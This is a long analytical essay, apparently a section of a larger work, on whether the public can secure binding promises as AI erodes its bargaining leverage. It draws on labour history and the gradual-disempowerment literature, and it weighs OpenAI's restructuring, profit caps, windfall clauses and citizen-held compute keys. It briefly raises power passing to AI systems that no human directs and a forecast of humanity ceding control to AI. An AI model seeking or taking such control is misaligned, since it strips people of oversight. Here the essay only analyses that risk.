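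Each of these groups had someone who could accept a deal and make most of its members follow it. The rising party needs this too, because it has little reason to make concessions if strikes or riots will continue anyway. The dockworkers' employers could deduct money from the fund for illegal stoppages, and they knew whom to hold responsible. A ruler who wanted to make a deal with a whole public would find nobody who could accept it on the public's behalf. An elected parliament comes closest, but the public cannot use it to bargain with a ruler or firms that already control it.

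Free-riding also makes it hard for a large public to create such an organization. If a general strike would bring each of 10 million workers $10,000, and each striker raises its chance of success by one in a million, joining is worth one cent to a worker who cares only about money. That worker does better to stay at work and hope others strike. The dockworkers' union partly solved this problem because it helped control hiring, and only registered men could draw on the fund. A public cannot easily withhold legal or economic improvements from people who did nothing to win them.

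The dockworkers' deal depended on excluding casual workers and the next generation. Employers could afford generous terms because they owed those groups nothing, and fully registered men had good reason to accept a deal that protected them first. A ruler could divide a public the same way, by compensating the workers best able to strike and offering little to everyone else.

The largest difference between these groups and a public losing power may be enforcement. Myanmar's generals could enforce their terms themselves. Dockworkers and screenwriters can turn to arbitrators and courts that their employers do not control, and for the moment they can also strike. A public bargaining with its rulers often has to rely on those rulers' courts and police, so it depends on them most just as it is losing its own leverage.

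These cases probably make preventive bargaining look easier than it is, because failed attempts may leave much less evidence than successful ones, which produce a contract or a constitution. In 1986, for example, Rupert Murdoch's newspapers moved production to a new plant at Wapping in London and dismissed about 5,500 striking print workers, who had no agreement to protect them. Those workers also had a union, so organization is not enough to secure terms.

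Albertus and Menaldo's study avoids part of this problem by including dictators who left without a constitution of their own. But it can't show what would have happened to dictators who stayed in power because they trusted no guarantee, and they may be the ones whose guarantees would have failed. A fairer test for workers would be to take every group threatened by the same machine, such as dockworkers in all the world's major ports in 1960, and count how many obtained lasting terms.

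## Whether AI creates this problem for the public (2021–2026)

The West Coast dockworkers recovered after 1971 because the ports still needed some of them. Several writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could remove even this leverage from almost everyone at once. Rulers have always needed people to work, pay taxes and carry weapons, and have had to treat them well enough to get their cooperation. If machines can do the work, bring in the revenue and keep order, rulers no longer have to treat people well to get these things.

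### Why rulers have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think states and economies serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice also matter, but perhaps less. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it.

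The closest existing case is what political scientists call a rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from oil or a similar source. Such a government needs little from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in much the same position, except that an oil state still needs human soldiers.

People could lose influence without anyone planning it. Firms that require humans to make decisions may lose business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

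In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) compares the owners of advanced AI to feudal lords. A lord needed peasants to grow his food, and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate, but an owner with capable robots might need nobody. Unrest would then disrupt production less, and surveillance would make it easier to suppress. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this would push q, the chance in any year that the public can credibly threaten an uprising, towards zero. Carvalho describes this as a worst case worth preparing for, not a forecast.

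The political scientist Carles Boix is less pessimistic in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021). He starts from the idea that democracy lasts when the losers of an election would rather accept the result than bear the burden of imposing a dictatorship. AI could widen inequality, which gives the rich more to lose from elections, and it could make opponents easier to watch and exclude. He still expects rich democracies to survive. He worries more about authoritarian states and about poorer countries, which may lose factory jobs as automated production moves back to rich ones.

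Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier think AGI could either strengthen the state until society can no longer restrain it, or strengthen private groups until the state can no longer govern them.

### Falling leverage and failed promises

All four works are mainly about who will have leverage, but a commitment problem also requires that the side gaining power be unable to make a binding promise. If the owners of AI could bind themselves today to pay the public a fixed share forever, the public could lose all its leverage and still receive its share.

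Carvalho builds directly on Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 paper for the point that European elites shared wealth and power to prevent unrest, but he makes little of their explanation of why money alone was not enough. He comes closest to a commitment argument when he discusses universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people expect governments to provide once machines do most of the work. He argues that elites who no longer need the population will have no reason to pay it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state would have economic leverage over people who live on such payments, who would have none in return.

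The missing half of the problem, whether a public can trust promises about later years, affects what it should ask for. If it faced only a decline in leverage, it could reasonably take the largest payments on offer for as long as they lasted. If it also can't trust those promises, it needs something now that will keep its value after its leverage has gone.

A slow decline may be enough to make promises fail. In the earlier example, the public has an income of 50 units a year, the elite can transfer at most 20 to it, and a revolt is worth 60. Suppose the public can threaten a revolt this year and, without AI, would have a 70% chance of being able to do so in any later year, but AI cuts that chance by a fixed proportion every year.

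| Yearly fall in the chance of a threat | What the elite's best promise is worth, per year | Enough to prevent a revolt? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | Yes |
| 2% | 60.4 | Barely |
| 3% | 59.2 | No |
| 10% | 55.1 | No |

If the fall were 3% a year, then a decade from now the public could still expect to threaten a revolt about every other year. It would see no obvious sign that its position was collapsing, yet the promise would already be worth less than a revolt.

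### How large the shift would be

Whether the shift is large enough to cause conflict depends partly on which jobs machines take over. Automating ordinary work reduces the damage a conflict does, while automating policing and soldiering reduces the public's chance of winning one. The table shows these effects separately for the running example, in which a ruler and a public divide 100 units.

| Who does the work and who keeps order | Ruler's chance of winning | Share that conflict destroys | Public's share in a peaceful deal |
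|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 0.6 | 20% | 32 to 52 |
| Machines do the work, people keep order | 0.6 | 2% | 39 to 41 |
| People do the work, machines keep order | 1.0 | 20% | 0 to 20 |
| Machines do both | 1.0 | 2% | 0 to 2 |

In the second row, a public whose labour is worthless can still claim about 40 units as long as it has a fair chance of taking over the state, because automated factories would keep running for whoever won. The public can no longer gain anything by striking, but it can still threaten to revolt. If it could only strike, it would be able to claim almost nothing.

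So automating force probably matters more than automating office work, and it has partly begun. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. A government that can find organizers before they act improves its odds of suppressing unrest, even without robot soldiers.

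A move from the first row to the last would easily exceed Powell's threshold if it happened within a year. Fighting now is worth 32 units a year to the public. With a discount factor of 0.95, receiving everything for one year and 2 units a year afterward is worth the equivalent of only 6.9 units a year. If the change were slower and the ruler gave the public half of all benefits in the meantime, the public would do better by accepting than by fighting now only if the change took at least 20 years.

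These figures assume that an uprising destroys only a fifth of all benefits. In a rich country it might destroy much more, and people with homes and pensions have more to lose than the rioters of 1848 did. Boix reports that over 90% of people in Europe and North America now have incomes that only the top 5% had in the early nineteenth century. He thinks the end of mass poverty has removed what may once have been the main cause of revolutions. If an uprising destroyed half of all benefits, fighting would be worth 20 units a year to the public rather than 32, and an 11-year transition on the same terms would be slow enough to keep the peace.

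### Whether the loss would be permanent

Earlier losses of leverage were often temporary. Workers who lost bargaining power in a depression regained it when employers started hiring again. The argument about AI is more worrying because, if it is right, the public might not regain its leverage.

People may stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. Carvalho gives the example of a Google DeepMind program that went from matching the median entrant in coding competitions to beating 85% of entrants. A school student who hears this is less likely to learn to code. The next generation of coders may then be weaker, so the same program would beat a larger share of them. If the owners of AI later broke their promises, a population that had lost these skills would find it hard to go back to running things itself.

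*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the work of Kulveit and colleagues, and similar accounts, for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stalls, people might lose only some of their leverage.

Even a temporary loss of power would do some damage. If the public could make no threats for the next ten years but could make them in half of all later years, the elite's best promise today would be worth 56.7 units a year. That is more than the 51 units if the public never recovered, but still less than a revolt would be worth.

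AI also depends on a few bottlenecks. When Carvalho wrote, one company in Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and one in the Netherlands made the equipment for printing them. The people who run such plants, or keep power flowing to data centres, might end up like the dockworkers of 1977, who were few but could stop a great deal. They seem unlikely to use that leverage for anyone else, given that the dockworkers left casual workers out of their deal.

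### Whether people can see it coming

A public that doesn't expect to lose power has no reason to try to prevent the loss. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job. He attributes the gap to wishful thinking. Both answers could be right, since a major impact on a quarter of all jobs would also be a major impact on the workforce. But people who expect the harm to fall on others are unlikely to take risks to prevent it.

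Prosperity could also hide the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which people grow richer through investments or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. People who judged by income would see each year as an improvement.

On the other hand, sudden job losses would be hard to miss. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) lists social unrest and political instability as possible results of widespread displacement by AGI. If so, q might rise before it falls, because angry and unemployed people have more reason to organize and less to lose. The public's best opportunity could therefore come in the middle of the transition, but that would be a bad time to bargain patiently, and the elite would have a strong motive to automate the police quickly.

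### How long the public has

Some writers suggest that the opportunity to act will close within a particular period. Carvalho says that events "will play out in the next few years", though in the same essay he calls the timing of the catastrophic risks unpredictable. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 40% chance that humanity will cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to human extinction. This is one person's judgement about extinction, and it doesn't include a date by which strikes or protests will have stopped working.

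A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability doesn't give that date either, because firms would still have to adopt the systems, adoption would have to make most workers dispensable, and governments would have to become able to keep order without many people. Each step can be slow. In one trial that Bullock and colleagues mention, a fraud-detection system correctly identified fake companies, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

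Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2030. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that firms will have replaced most workers by 2035, and if they have, a 50% chance that governments will be able to manage without human police by then. The chance of all three would then be 20%. Quoting only the 80% figure would make the public seem likely to lose its leverage much sooner than these assumptions imply.

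The public could also lose its leverage sooner than predicted, because better surveillance might prevent large protests long before machines can do most jobs. Organizing takes time, so the public has to start well before its leverage ends. Any predicted year therefore combines several guesses, most of which have little evidence behind them. This is a reason to distrust the date, but it doesn't show that the public can safely wait.

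### What has changed so far

At the start of 2025, Carvalho saw considerable evidence that AI was making people more productive in jobs such as customer support and software development. Bullock and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 750 management consultants. Those using AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average, and the quality of their work was over 40% higher, but AI could worsen their results on tasks beyond its abilities. Many workers saw potential in such tools, but employers' restrictions and a need for training often limited their use.

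Earlier automation had already changed which jobs people do. Boix reports that the share of working-age Americans in routine jobs fell from almost 45% in the mid-1980s to 31% in 2014, while the share in professional and managerial jobs rose. This probably moved bargaining power from some workers to others more than it reduced workers' bargaining power overall.

These findings suggest that AI had begun to change how people work but had not yet removed the public's economic leverage. They date from early 2025 or before, so they don't measure how many people newer systems could replace. Workers in the United States have received roughly 60% of national income for most of the past century. Boix cites a fall from about 64% to 58% after the mid-1980s, most of which happened before modern AI. An economy that pays more than half its income to workers would suffer badly if they all stopped working.

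Workers may find it harder to stop work together than their grandparents did. Boix notes that about a third of American workers belonged to unions after the Second World War, compared with about a tenth when he was writing. This decline has probably reduced the threat of a general strike more than AI has so far. Workers can therefore lose their leverage while nearly everyone still has a job, which makes employment figures an imperfect measure of it.

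### Who would have to keep the promise

Fearon's model has one rising party, and everyone knows who it is. With AI, the rising party could be a government, a few companies, or anyone with enough capital to buy robots. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that power could pass to AI systems that no human really directs, in which case a promise from today's owners would offer little protection even if they meant to keep it.

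Carvalho sees an opportunity in this uncertainty. People who don't yet know whether they will be among the winners have a reason to protect the losers, much as parties facing a close election have a reason to create a strong court. This reasoning may apply to most wealthy people, whose professions and businesses are also at risk, but it is less likely to persuade the main shareholders of a leading AI company, who have a fair idea that they will be among the winners.

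Competition makes promises harder to keep. If one company sincerely intends to give half its profits to the public, a rival that gives nothing can spend the money it keeps on better systems and take the first company's customers, leaving no profits to share. Governments face a similar problem if AI companies can move abroad to avoid taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that restraints on AI will probably be stopgaps, because the more value is lost to a restraint, the more people gain by getting around it.

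Boix thinks mobile wealth is good for democracy, because owners who can move their assets out of reach have less to fear from voters. But this mobility also makes democracy less valuable to voters. In the earlier example, the vote is worth 70 units a year to the public because the public can tax the elite 20. If the elite could move most of its wealth, so that the public could collect at most 5, the vote would be worth 55, which is less than a revolt would be worth. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm the family's land and keep its house. Since the family no longer sells anything or pays wages, there is very little to tax.

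AI might also make some promises easier to keep. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it could support commitment devices such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. These could help two companies that both answer to a court. They would do less for a public bargaining with its rulers, because even with automatic payments, someone would still have to stop the rulers from seizing the account or changing the program.

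### Votes and wealth without work

Pensioners no longer work and seldom riot, yet politicians compete for their votes and pay them large sums every year. When courts uphold pensions, they don't consider what pensioners could do by striking. This may be the best everyday evidence that people can keep their political rights after they stop being economically useful.

Boix argues more generally that if AI harms most voters, parties can win elections by offering remedies such as retraining, redistribution or limits on the technology. He expects this process to restore conditions under which most people accept democracy, as long as the shock is not too large or abrupt. The historical record also looks reassuring. Boix counts 69 cases of a democracy becoming a dictatorship between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income per person above $10,000.

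Norway is another encouraging case. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps a country with strong institutions will keep them when its government stops needing taxpayers.

But every rich democracy in Boix's data needed its people to work, fight and staff the government, and so does Norway, so the record doesn't cover what happens when that need disappears. Pensioners, too, have working children who expect pensions of their own, so a government that cheated pensioners would anger people it still depends on. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice and to draft laws that few people can follow. A government that no longer needed its people would also lose less by restricting civil liberties.

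Boix says that elections can correct the problem only if politicians remain accountable to voters, and he doubts that this accountability is secure. In the United States, the richest 0.01% of households gave between 10% and 15% of campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. They had once given about as much as trade unions, but by 2012 they gave four times as much as the unions did. Owners of AI could also use campaign contributions to influence laws, even if elections continued.

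A separate reason for hope is that AI could make its owners so rich that sharing would cost them relatively little. If their income rose from 100 units to 1,000, a transfer of 20 would cost them 2% of it instead of 20%. Boix cites research suggesting that inequality no longer threatens democracy in very rich countries, apparently because wealthy people there mind taxes less. Owners might keep a promise that costs so little out of habit or mild goodwill. Carvalho is sceptical because he expects elites to live apart from everyone else and lose any sense of shared identity with them. He also thinks the AI boom might not arrive if people lose their skills and incomes. Land and energy would still be scarce, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could outbid people for both.

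### Work that people still do

People have predicted mass unemployment before, and earlier machines created new jobs as well as destroying old ones. Carvalho answers that displaced workers could previously move from physical to mental work, where people had the advantage. If machines are better at mental work too, workers may have no other kind of work to move to. This is plausible but not certain, since people might still prefer a human nurse or teacher, and robots may remain expensive.

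In 2021, Boix thought the most probable outcome was that AI would replace everyone except highly skilled workers. Those workers would still have real leverage, but they would be a minority whose interests might be closer to the owners', and the elite could keep them happy while ignoring everyone else.

The bargaining argument also depends less on how many people have jobs than on whether anyone powerful would suffer if those people stopped working. Millions might live quite well as companions, guides or performers for the rich. If they all went on strike, their employers would go without company or entertainment for a while but would still have food, electricity and police. Such jobs would soften the loss of income without restoring the threat that made earlier promises credible.

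### Divided elites and stronger citizens

Elites rarely agree, and divisions among them have helped the public before. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, or on a sympathetic faction, to protect competition and freedom. He also considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap to build and run, an outcome he thought more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model in January 2025. Many countries and small organizations could then have their own powerful systems, and no company could threaten to cut them off.

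Cheap AI would spread power among more owners, but it might not bring back the need for workers. Carvalho expects people who already have capital and connections to benefit most. Rival elites also appeal to the public because it can provide things like votes, recruits or crowds in the street. If they can win with money and machines, they have less reason to seek popular support. So elite competition protects the public best while elections still decide who governs.

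AI could also strengthen the public directly. Bullock and colleagues describe people using it to organize, hide their activities from the state and negotiate agreements that used to be too complicated. A union with capable AI lawyers and organizers might achieve far more than a union of the same size today. In principle, this could offset some or all of the public's loss of economic leverage.

Boix finds little evidence that earlier digital tools have helped opposition movements make authoritarian states democratic, although he quotes the political scientist Larry Diamond, who called the internet a "liberation technology" in 2010. Governments learned to use the same tools to find their opponents and spread their own version of events. The same may happen with AI, since it helps people coordinate but doesn't protect them from arrest. Better organization won't do much to reassure workers who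 stay home because joining a strike is dangerous.

Even if private groups became strong enough to resist the state, the wider public might not benefit. Bullock and colleagues warn that such a state could lose its ability to govern. A public that depends on the state to tax AI companies and enforce its rights would then be legally entitled to a share but unable to collect it.

### States that fear a rival's AI

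The same reasoning could apply between states. If one country seemed about to build AI that would give it a decisive military advantage, its rivals might attack first, because the leader could not credibly promise to leave them alone afterwards. Carvalho mentions that countries that concentrate their AI in one place risk having their data centres bombed. Rivals can easily see large data centres but not better software, so they would have to act on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq. Such a war is less likely than the theory alone suggests, because followers have sometimes caught up quickly, which would make the advantage brief, and because attacking a nuclear-armed state could destroy far more than the attacker hoped to save.

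## What has been promised to the public about AI, and what could bind (2020–2026)

AI companies made some of their promises to the public when they were small and needed goodwill, staff and money. They have since become far more powerful, so we can see how a few of those promises have fared. Nobody knows yet whether AI will take away the public's leverage. If it does, people will have to rely on what companies and governments have already bound themselves to do.

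### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money and promised to limit what investors could earn (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The company negotiated later caps with each investor, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple.

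In May 2025 the company announced that it would drop the cap. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. He added that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to serve everyone who wanted its services. According to Fortune (2025), he also said that easier access to capital would help with mergers and acquisitions. It is hard to call the change a breach of contract, because the company had warned in its 2019 announcement that it might update its structure "as the world changes".

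The restructuring took effect in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. It will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion, which they would have collected before the nonprofit got anything.

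| Total value the company creates for its owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the extra shares |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit gains from the change if the company does fairly well but loses heavily if it does extraordinarily well. The public is also most likely to have lost its leverage in the second case. The extra shares would offset some of that loss, but the company describes them only as "significant".

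The exchange may still have been reasonable. The Foundation now owns the same kind of shares as Microsoft, which holds about 27%, so it would be difficult to cheat the Foundation as a shareholder without cheating Microsoft too. The Foundation may be better off with a smaller claim that powerful investors have reason to defend than with a larger one it would have to defend alone.

The public has no right to any of this money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and protection against AI's risks. These may be good causes, but the Foundation's directors choose them. Divided equally, the original stake would come to about $16 per person worldwide.

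### The officials who could say no

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with the company "on behalf of the People of the State of California". Most publics have nobody who can sign an agreement for them, but California's did because the company held charitable assets.

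The two officials won many concessions. The Foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company must notify Delaware's attorney general before any major change in governance, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Critics of the company counted 20 concessions in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still thought it contrary to the charity's mission.

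Other critics doubt that the Foundation has much real control over the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes the nonprofit as only nominally in charge. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and one more was due to leave the company's board within a year.

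The attorneys general could extract concessions because a lawsuit would have delayed a company that was in a hurry to raise money. For those concessions to hold, their successors will have to be equally willing to sue, and the company will have to remain vulnerable to the threat of a lawsuit.

### Anthropic's pledge and the White House accord

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it removed that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this condition is that a company that stops alone may lose the market to a less careful one. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the condition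 may seldom require anyone to stop.

Anthropic could make this change by rewriting its own policy, but OpenAI had to negotiate with two governments for almost a year and give up part of what it wanted. Both companies were responding to competition, and OpenAI's change was harder mainly because of the law.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though public embarrassment might still deter a company from abandoning it. It is too recent to have much of a record, and it concerns safety rather than the sharing of wealth.

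Both companies have also suggested ways to share the gains from AI, summarized in the May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, a tax on robots and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance. Anthropic has floated taxes on computing power and national investment funds. These are ideas for governments to adopt, so neither company would break a promise by opposing them later.

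These three prominent cases suggest that whether an AI company keeps a promise depends less on its sincerity when making it than on who else has to agree before the company can go back on it. The cases can't show how often AI companies keep their word, because broken promises attract more attention than kept ones.

### Four questions for any scheme

The same reasoning applies to schemes that nobody has adopted yet. A public that expects to lose leverage should ask when each scheme would pay out, who would enforce it once the public could not, and what the rising party would lose by repealing it. It should also ask whether the scheme transfers only income or a source of power, which was Fearon's remedy for a rising state.

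**Cash payments.** In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a universal basic income financed by taxes on capital could greatly reduce income inequality even if machines did all essential work. But the same people would still own the capital, and the researchers expect these owners to avoid the tax, move capital abroad or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their profits.

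Slower growth in the payment may be the most dangerous of these, because it requires no repeal. If the economy grows by 10% a year and the payment by 7%, the payment's share of the economy halves in 25 years. Recipients would still get richer every year, and each year's loss of share would seem too small to fight over.

**The windfall clause.** *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. For example, a company might promise half of any annual profit above 1% of the world's output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion, several times what any company has ever earned in a year. Signing costs a company little because the clause will probably never take effect, and if the company does become that rich, it can afford to pay.

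Courts can enforce a contract of this kind if somebody has the right to sue. But a company earning 1% of the world's output would have enormous resources to fight the case or change the law. OpenAI's profit cap was similar to a windfall clause, and the company replaced it long before it had any excess profits to hand over.

The profits might also go to the owners of hardware rather than to software developers. Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI can do all essential work, the scarce input will be physical capital such as computer chips and robots, because software can be copied onto all available hardware. In their model, the share of income going to physical capital then approaches 100%, leaving almost none for AI software. In that case, a clause signed only by software developers would collect very little.

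**Public ownership.** Universal basic capital gives each person a share of the income from capital, usually through a public fund that holds shares in companies. Of the policies Growiec and colleagues survey, only this one changes who owns capital, and its value rises automatically as capital grows. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again.

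Courts that protect other shareholders would have reason to protect the fund, and a government that seized it might frighten investors. This protection is far from complete: Argentina's government took over private pension accounts in 2008, and majority owners can sometimes move a profitable business into a company where the fund has no stake. Voting shares would transfer some power as well as income, but the fund's managers would cast the votes.

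**Constitutional rights.** A constitution can make repeal difficult by requiring a large majority, though governments that replace departing dictators often annul what they inherit. The details of the protection also matter. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put some of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund whose principal the legislature cannot spend. The amendment did not guarantee the yearly dividend that the fund later began to pay residents. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, even though Alaskans could still vote and strike, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

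Constitutional rights also depend on institutions that growing inequality may damage. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, describe a feedback loop in which inequality gives the wealthy more influence over government, and the weakened democracy becomes less able to reduce inequality. They propose stronger unions and limits on the influence of money in politics, which would help the public defend any other gains it makes.

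| Scheme | When it pays | Who enforces it once the public has no leverage | What the rising party would lose by repealing it | What it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Every year | The government that makes the payments | Little, and it can let them lag behind growth instead | Income |
| Windfall clause | Only if a signatory's profits become enormous | Courts, if someone has the right to sue | Some reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit | Income |
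| Profit-sharing triggered by unemployment | Only after a measured loss of jobs | Courts and statistical agencies, or a trustee who already holds the shares | Little if it is only a promise, more if it has to seize shares | Income |
| Public ownership | Whenever companies pay dividends | Courts, with some support from other shareholders | Investors' confidence that their own shares are safe | Ownership, and some power if the shares carry votes |
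| Citizen-held computing power | From the start, through rent | The government and the operators of data centres | The output of the locked chips until it can replace them | A source of power, if nobody can bypass the locks |
| Constitutional rights | Depends on the right | Courts, and officials who obey them | The effort of winning a large majority, or the risk of openly breaking the law | Legal power |

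None of these schemes has an enforcer that is sure to stay independent of the rising party. Citizen-held computing power and profit-sharing triggered by unemployment are the hardest to judge, because each has an advantage the others lack. Control over computing power might give people leverage to replace the strike, and the profit-sharing would cost companies almost nothing if the feared job losses never came.

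### Paying only if jobs disappear

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that policy could commit AI companies to share profits and compensate workers only if unemployment reaches a set level, so governments would not have to guess today whether AI will destroy jobs.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trigger will be reached, after which companies would owe 20 units a year indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.95, those payments would be worth 400 units when they began. Ignoring the delay before then, the promise has an expected cost of only 40 units at signing, so companies may sign willingly. But if the trigger is reached, breaking the promise would save them 400 units. Their willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that they would pay.

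Companies could make the promise stronger by handing shares to a trustee now and keeping the dividends while employment stayed high. If the trigger were reached, the trustee would begin paying the dividends to the public. Companies that wanted to escape the promise would then have to take the shares back, which is harder than withholding a payment. The trustee would need to be outside the companies' control, and probably outside the government's.

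Choosing the trigger would also be difficult, because official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. If 600 of 1,000 adults have jobs and 25 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 4%. If 125 of the workers then lose their jobs and give up looking, the rate rises only to 5%, even though more than a fifth of the jobs are gone.

The essay cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 and 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly, so a trigger set at 7% unemployment might never be reached. The economists expected a larger fall in the share of people who have a job or are looking for one.

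A low trigger has the opposite fault, because ordinary recessions would set it off. American unemployment rose from about 5% to 10% between 2007 and 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. If the rule required proof that AI had caused the job losses, companies could dispute the proof every year, partly with data that only they have. The essay acknowledges that nobody can yet measure these losses precisely or attribute them to AI, and it urges AI companies to concentrate on improving the data.

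Labour's share of national income might be a better trigger. It would capture falling wages and people who had stopped looking for work, and nobody would have to prove why the share fell. But statisticians revise these figures for years afterwards, so payments might start late. No economic trigger would go off if the public lost its leverage through better surveillance while most people still had jobs.

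### Giving citizens control of computing power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, observe that distributing wealth may achieve little if governments later withhold it. They suggest that states could also give each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the share or lease it to others. They compare the leverage this would give citizens to workers' power to withhold their labour.

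In the running example, the public can hope for at most 2 of the 100 units once machines do both the work and the policing. If citizens could shut down a fifth of production by withholding their keys, they could demand up to 20 units, even if they had no chance of overthrowing anyone.

That figure holds only if production stays shut down. If the owners could build replacements within a year, they would lose 20 units once. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is 1% of the value of all future production, so the threat would be worth at most about 1 unit a year. The leverage depends on how long the owners would have to do without the locked chips.

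Citizens would also need a share of all computing power, including new capacity, rather than a fixed number of chips. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to leading AI models doubles every six months. If total capacity grew at that rate, chips that made up 20% of the total today would make up just over 1% in two years. Builders of new data centres would have a strong incentive to leave the locks out.

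Citizens might also find it hard to withhold their keys together. Someone who needed the rent from leasing out a key would be reluctant to withhold it unless millions of others did the same, much as a worker hesitates to strike alone. Someone who had signed a ten-year lease would have no key to withhold. Short leases and a fund to support people during a shutdown would help, but citizens would need something like a union to organize either.

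A more basic difficulty is who would guard the system. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments will withhold wealth, but a government that issued the keys could presumably cancel or replace them. A ruler with automated police could also arrest people who refused to activate their share. Strikers have always faced arrest, but a government that jails its miners still needs someone to dig the coal, while a government that can reissue a key doesn't need the person it jailed.

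The keys would therefore protect people better from companies than from their own government. Cancelling them would affect everyone on the same day, which might be their main advantage against a government. People find it easier to resist together when they can all see that the other side has broken the rules, whereas a basic income can shrink for years without an obvious moment to object.

The proposal takes up only a few sentences of a long paper on national security, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how to design the locks or whom to trust with them. A convincing version would have to make the chips stop working if anyone tried to remove a citizen's control, and ensure that no single government could override that safeguard. Such a version would also let some citizens, or anyone who stole enough keys, disrupt hospitals and electricity.

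### The case for waiting

Any scheme strong enough to survive the public's loss of leverage will also be hard to correct if it turns out to be a mistake, and there are good reasons to expect mistakes. The shift in power may not come. In the survey of economists, the typical forecast was modest growth and unemployment of around 5%. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* recalls that educated people in the 1960s were wrongly sure that overpopulation would be the defining problem of their age.

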